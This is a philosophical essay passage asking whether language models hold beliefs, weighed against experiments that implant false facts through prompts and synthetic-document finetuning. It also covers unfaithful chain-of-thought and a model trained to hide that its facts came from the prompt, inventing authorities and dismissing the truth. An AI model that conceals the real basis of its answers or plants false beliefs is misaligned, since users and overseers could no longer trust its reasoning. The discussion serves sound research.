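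Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have stable dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief and desire requires. They aren't worried that many models can only write, since a person who could only write might still have beliefs. They worry more that a small change to a question can change what a model does. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another has no interest in it. Or perhaps a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different outputs, and models often say things they don't believe. If so, the mismatch might show in their activations.

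However, perfect access to activations doesn't tell us exactly what they represent. Goldstein and Levinstein also accept that a representation counts as a belief only if it guides behaviour in a fairly stable way. A representationalist therefore still needs some of the behavioural evidence that they find so limited.

The behavioural evidence has grown considerably since Goldstein and Levinstein's 2024 preprint, which made the same comparison between the two approaches. The published version adds a discussion of coding agents, which break a task into parts, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. An interpretationist can naturally attribute to such an agent beliefs about the code and a desire to give the user what they asked for. Goldstein and Levinstein mention three complications: the user supplies the goal, each session starts without any memory of the last, and the agent's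 training, standing instructions and user may influence its behaviour in conflicting ways. The supplied goals seem the least worrying, since an employee can sincerely want to finish a job her manager gave her. An agent that works for hours also leaves a long record of choices, and researchers can rerun it from many points along the way. The published version describes better internal methods too, including activation oracles.

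### A model that says what its activations mark as false

Azaria and Mitchell claimed in the title of their 2023 paper that a model's internal state "knows" when the model is lying, but probes like theirs failed on simple negated sentences. In a more informative experiment, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) got models to act on 24 false claims and then investigated whether the models believed the claims. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

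The researchers started with prompts. For each false claim, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 system prompts (instructions a model reads before the conversation starts), made these as convincing as possible, and chose the one that worked best. They then gave Llama 3.3 70B tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

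The prompted model generally acted on the false claims, except for the most absurd ones. But it often gave them up when a second model argued against them over four turns. It gave them up much more readily when told to answer from common sense and first principles. Its internal representations of the claims also differed from its representations of things it really knew. Slocum and colleagues take this to indicate that the model "knows" the claims are false.

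Suppose the prompted model has just set an oven to 450°F, and a probe classifies "Cakes normally bake at 450°F" as false. There are at least four possible verdicts:

- *Behaviour decides.* The model believes the claim if attributing that belief makes the best sense of everything it does and would do.
- *Internals decide.* The model believes whatever its belief-like internal states represent, so if the probe is reading those states correctly, it doesn't believe the claim.
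- *There are two states.* One guides the oven code and another stores what the model learned about baking, and people use "belief" for both.
- *There is no determinate belief.* The facts don't settle whether the model believes the claim.

Curry (2021), in *How Beliefs are like Colors*, distinguishes the beliefs that people attribute to each other in everyday life from the inner states that some cognitive scientists call beliefs, and argues that either can occur without the other. He compares this to the way the colours we see don't always correspond to the physical properties of objects. For example, two fabrics that reflect light differently can match under a shop's lamps, and it would be odd to ask whether our eyes or the reflectance measurements were right about the match. Curry thinks interpretationism gives an attractive account of everyday beliefs as long as we don't confuse them with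 the inner states.

For the prompted model, though, we can probably avoid choosing between the four. The oven code alone suggests that the model believes the claim, but an interpreter should also consider the arguments in which it backs down. Its behaviour as a whole looks like that of someone going along with an instruction until somebody asks what they really think, and the activations support the same interpretation. One could still say there are two states, but the state behind the oven code would then be mere acceptance, as it seemed to be for Sturgeon, Africa and Black's lightly trained role-players.

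A conflict between a few outputs and the activations may disappear when we collect more outputs. The conflict would be harder to resolve if the model defended a claim against every challenge while its activations still represented the claim as false. An interpretationist would say that the model believed the claim. A representationalist could disagree, but only if the internal representation had some effect elsewhere.

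Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs that a model's activations register a claim as false. They used the Jacobian lens, which lists the words an activation disposes a model to produce. They put false facts in the system prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B, and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" surfaced at the middle layers. The words surfaced much more strongly than when the prompt contained no fact. But Qwen3-8B wouldn't reliably assert the false facts itself, so they had it read answers written by another model that did. The result shows that activations can register a claim as false while a model processes text asserting it, but not what happens when a model chooses to lie.

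### Training a model on a false fact

Besides prompting, which doesn't change a model's weights, Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document finetuning to try to change what the model had learned. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, including textbook passages and news articles, as if the false claim were true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, usually implanting one false claim at a time.

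The trained models used the claims in the same sorts of tasks as the prompted models did, but were much harder to talk out of them. When the researchers warned a model that it had just been trained on something false and told it to reason from first principles, it was only slightly less likely to assert the claim. In debates, the models often argued back and cited details from the invented documents. Slocum and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, on six false claims, and the implanted claims held up well even when it was asked to think for up to 30 steps before answering. Claims that were at least conceivable also had internal representations similar to those of genuine knowledge. In such cases, the model counts as believing the claim whether we judge by its behaviour or by its internals.

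Results were more mixed for absurd claims. One model was trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law, under which doubling the distance between two bodies divides the force by eight, rather than by four as under the real inverse square law. The model used the cube law to solve physics problems, and training of this kind also affected estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when researchers showed the model a text containing the law and asked what was false in it, the model could identify the law. The internal representations of such claims could also be distinguished from those of genuine knowledge.

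More behavioural evidence may not help here, since the behaviour is already mixed. The case that there is no determinate belief is much stronger than it was for the oven, and this may be what Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing. The two-state verdict is also plausible. Physics students can recite Newton's laws in an exam and still make predictions about a thrown ball that violate them, probably because different kinds of question draw on different things they have learned. The two-state verdict would gain support if researchers found one set of activations that controlled the calculations and another that controlled the criticism, and could edit each without changing the other.

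Activations don't straightforwardly settle what a model believes. If a probe distinguishes the cube law from genuine knowledge, the model may doubt the law, or the probe may be detecting that the law came from a few weeks' worth of unusual documents rather than from the original training. Detecting the law's origin wouldn't show doubt, since a person can remember that she read something last Tuesday and still believe it. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could implant a surprising truth in the same way and see whether the probe also distinguishes it from what the model learned in its original training.

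The scoring may also hide some in-between beliefs. Slocum and colleagues used another model to judge whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and they excluded answers that were too ambiguous to classify. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 45 fit the false claim, 15 fit the true one and 40 are ambiguous. The reported rate would be 45 out of 60, or 75%, which makes the model seem to believe the false claim fairly firmly. But the 40 excluded answers could be evidence that it has no determinate belief.

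Sutradhar and Roger found a conflict in the opposite direction, where the activations look more like belief than the behaviour does. They wanted a single model that would believe any false fact they put between special tags in its system prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and trained Qwen3-8B on a few hundred documents for each, always with the relevant fact in the tags. They then tested it on new facts and measured its "belief rate", the share of answers that act on the fact without mentioning the tags or the prompt. On simple questions, this rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

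The lens gave no sign that the trained model regarded the new facts as false. Words like "wrong" surfaced no more than they did when the model recalled true facts. Sutradhar and Roger had fitted the lens to the original model, so the training might simply have broken it. As a partial check, they also trained 25 models on one false fact each, and in those models the same lens still detected false facts other than the implanted one. But in the model trained to use the tags, falsity words were also weaker than in the original when a false statement appeared outside the tags. The training may therefore have made the model less inclined to register falsehood in general, as well as making it accept what was in the tags.

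The trained model was easier to talk out of a fact than models trained on that fact alone. In one test, a user asked if it was sure, then said that authoritative sources contradicted it. Backing down doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the fact and that the lens missed this, because Sturgeon, Africa and Black's model often failed to defend even true statements. The model may believe the tagged facts, but with less confidence. We can't test this by counting falsity words, because a person who is 60% sure of something may, like a person who is 99% sure, have no thought of its being false.

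Training on false documents can also change more than one belief. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including well-known fictions such as Hogwarts and invented materials such as "orrenite". Models trained on a single false fact became much worse at telling real things from invented ones, while the model trained to use the tags kept most of that ability. A person who picked up a false belief about ovens would not normally become less sure that Hogwarts is fictional. If documents about ovens have that effect on a model, we should be cautious about describing it as the same model plus one new belief.

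### When the written reasoning leaves something out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues drew attention to a different conflict. The reasoning a model writes down may not reflect what produced its answer. Suppose researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint that the answer is B, and 100 times without the hint. It chooses B 80 times with the hint and 30 times without it. If the hint never turns the model away from B, it changes the answer to B in about 50 of those 80 cases. If the written reasoning mentions the hint in only 10 of them, at least about 40 explanations leave out something that decided the answer.

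A model's written reasoning is behaviour, because anyone can read it and treat it as the model's account of its own thinking. It is also part of the computation, because later activations depend on what the model has already written. If a researcher changes "carry the 1" to "carry the 2" halfway through a model's written sum, the final answer may well change.

A sentence in a model's reasoning can help cause its answer and still be misleading about why the model gave that answer. Suppose a hint leads the model to write that a shop must close at six, and that sentence leads it to choose B. Changing the sentence would change the answer, but a reader couldn't tell from the text that the model wrote the sentence because of the hint.

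Unfaithful reasoning is an awkward example of behaviour conflicting with activations, because the model's explanation also conflicts with its other behaviour, namely the choices it makes with and without a hint. A researcher can discover this without examining activations. An interpretationist should give those choices more weight than the explanation, as we do when a shopper insists that the brand made no difference but always picks the famous one. Activations can add evidence when we don't know which influence to vary. In Fraser-Taliente and Kantamneni's experiment with odd and even numbers, the model's output never mentioned the reward, but descriptions of its activations did.

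Sutradhar and Roger's model sometimes wrote things like "the provided facts state that..." in its reasoning, so they trained it further to leave out its source. It earned a reward only if it acted on the false fact and never named the tags or the system prompt as the source, either in its reasoning or in its answer. Afterwards it cited the prompt less often, even on kinds of question that hadn't appeared in this training. Yet the facts in the tests were new, so the model could only have got them from the prompt. Even before the extra training, the model sometimes presented a fact as its own knowledge, invented authorities to support it and dismissed the truth as outdated.

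The belief rate was bound to improve after this, since the researchers had trained the model directly to do what it measures. They acknowledge that this makes their measurements harder to trust. Another problem is that citing a source doesn't show disbelief, since people cite newspapers they believe. If a prompt says that a country withdrew an application last month, and the model can't have learned this in training, "According to the information provided" is a reasonable thing to write. The low belief rates for recent events may therefore underestimate how many of those facts the model believed.

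We also have to distinguish the fact itself from the proposition that the model got it from the prompt. Unfaithful reasoning is mainly evidence about where the model believes its answer came from, and the model may sincerely believe the fact while giving the wrong account of its source. If behaviour determines what the model believes, it seems to believe that it knew the fact all along, at least until someone finds a question that makes it mention the prompt. If its internals determine this instead, we need to know whether any of its activations represent the prompt as the source. Counting falsity words doesn't show this, but researchers could use the lens to look for words such as "provided" or ask an activation oracle where the fact came from.

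If researchers found that the model represented the true source of its answer, and that this representation affected what the model did elsewhere, it would be fair to say that the model knew the source and concealed it. We could also say the model has two states, one that tracks the source and one that controls the explanation. If researchers found no such representation, the model might have no belief about the source, and its false explanation might not be concealing anything. People often have no idea why they chose one pair of socks over another, but still offer a reason when asked.

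### Whose belief is it?

All four verdicts depend on the assumption that a single thing has the belief, lacks it, or has both states. But when someone talks to a chatbot, several things might have beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein say that questions about representation are mainly about the language model, while questions about dispositions to act are mainly about the chatbot that developers build on top of it. If the behaviour shows what the chatbot believes and the activations show what the model represents, the two kinds of evidence may not conflict.

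According to Congdon, Chalmers considers four candidates for what we talk to in a conversation with an AI system. The first is the model itself, such as GPT-4o, and the second is a piece of hardware that runs it. The third is a virtual instance of the model, which need not correspond to any single machine. The fourth is a thread, a sequence of such instances linked by a conversation because the system passes the earlier text to each new instance. According to the abstract of Chalmers's talk on the Bay Area Science site, we are best understood as talking to virtual entities tied to threads.

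Attributing beliefs to threads is appealing because it avoids problems with attributing them to models or machines. A model such as GPT-4o takes part in huge numbers of conversations at once, and if every conversation's beliefs belonged to the model, it would believe both that the budget is in the archive folder and that it is in the trash. A machine may also serve many users, and it may hand a conversation over to another machine halfway through. Chalmers compares the thread to an online shopping cart, which remains a single thing even though various machines keep track of it. He also draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers remember nothing of their outside lives while at work.

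Attributing beliefs to threads resolves conflicts between conversations. If a model says that cakes bake at 450°F in a conversation with a misleading prompt and 350°F in one without it, the two threads may have different beliefs. But this doesn't resolve the conflict between the oven code and the activations that mark 450°F as false, because both come from the same conversation. To attribute the conflicting beliefs to different bearers, we need two bearers within one thread.

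Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, propose that the character a user talks to can have beliefs of its own. They are replying to Jonathan Birch, who calls the apparent companion in a chat an illusion because consecutive replies may come from different data centres. Keeling and Street locate the character in the conversation rather than in any machine. They rely on Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if describing data in terms of it is more efficient than listing every detail. On this view, a character has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it is the most efficient and reliable way to predict the conversation. Keeling and Street argue that the view makes such beliefs plausible, but they don't argue that the view is true.

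Interpretationism can be tested on a game of Dungeons and Dragons in which Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict much of what the Queen does by attributing desires to her. But he can do just as well by attributing to Roberta a wish to keep the game going and some beliefs about how the Queen would act, and this still works when Roberta steps out of character to argue about the rules. Attributing desires to the Queen as well would not improve his predictions, so an interpretationist has no reason to attribute a separate mind to her.

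Keeling and Street think chatbots are different because nobody stands behind the character as Roberta stands behind the Queen. Several models may produce one conversation. Outside dialogues, trained models may produce formatted data that makes no sense as the output of a unified agent. The user doesn't make up the character either, as Chuck does in the film *Cast Away* when he befriends a volleyball called Wilson. Two people who disagree about what a chatbot's character will do can find out who is right by asking it something.

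We might say that a character in the conversation believes cakes bake at 450°F, while the underlying model represents this as false. That removes the contradiction, but Keeling and Street can't say that the model disbelieves the claim, because they deny that it has a mind. They could treat the activations as part of the mechanism that produces the character. Or they could attribute the disbelief to the default assistant, a character that training has shaped in some detail and that is now playing another character.

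Their argument about the Queen suggests a way to decide whether to posit an extra character. The prompted model wrote code for 450°F and backed down when challenged. We can predict both if we assume that the assistant is going along with the prompt without believing it. If we instead assume a separate character who sincerely believes the claim, we can predict the code but need another explanation for the retreat, so the explanation without a separate character is better here. Keeling and Street concede that an instruction as brief as "You are a pirate" may not create a character whose beliefs help us predict anything. The models that Sturgeon, Africa and Black trained more intensively are better candidates for having separate characters, since they usually defended their characters' false beliefs.

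According to Keeling and Street, a character that drifts gradually over a long conversation may remain the same believer, as a child does while growing up, but a prompt that abruptly overrides the model's usual behaviour may replace one character with another. This gives a reply to Congdon's complaint that a model's quasi-beliefs invert when he tells it to play a villain. The villain may be a new character, so no character's quasi-beliefs need have changed.

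Characters also limit what activations can establish about belief. Researchers have found directions in activation space that correspond to particular characters. Keeling and Street hold that a character that exists only as such a direction is a potential mind, and becomes an actual one when its dispositions show up in a conversation. On their view, finding a flat-earther's direction in a network would not show that anyone believes the Earth is flat.

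If we resolved every conflict by adding another bearer of beliefs, no model could ever contradict itself, and the attributions would be worthless. The inverse cube model is a useful test because its training changed the weights that every conversation shares. Researchers could have it solve a problem with the cube law and then, in the same conversation and without giving it a new role, ask it to find the errors in its solution. If it called the law false and then used it again in the next problem, we couldn't resolve the conflict by saying that a problem-solving thread believes in the law and a critical thread doesn't. Positing two characters would help only if we could tell in advance which of them would answer the next question.
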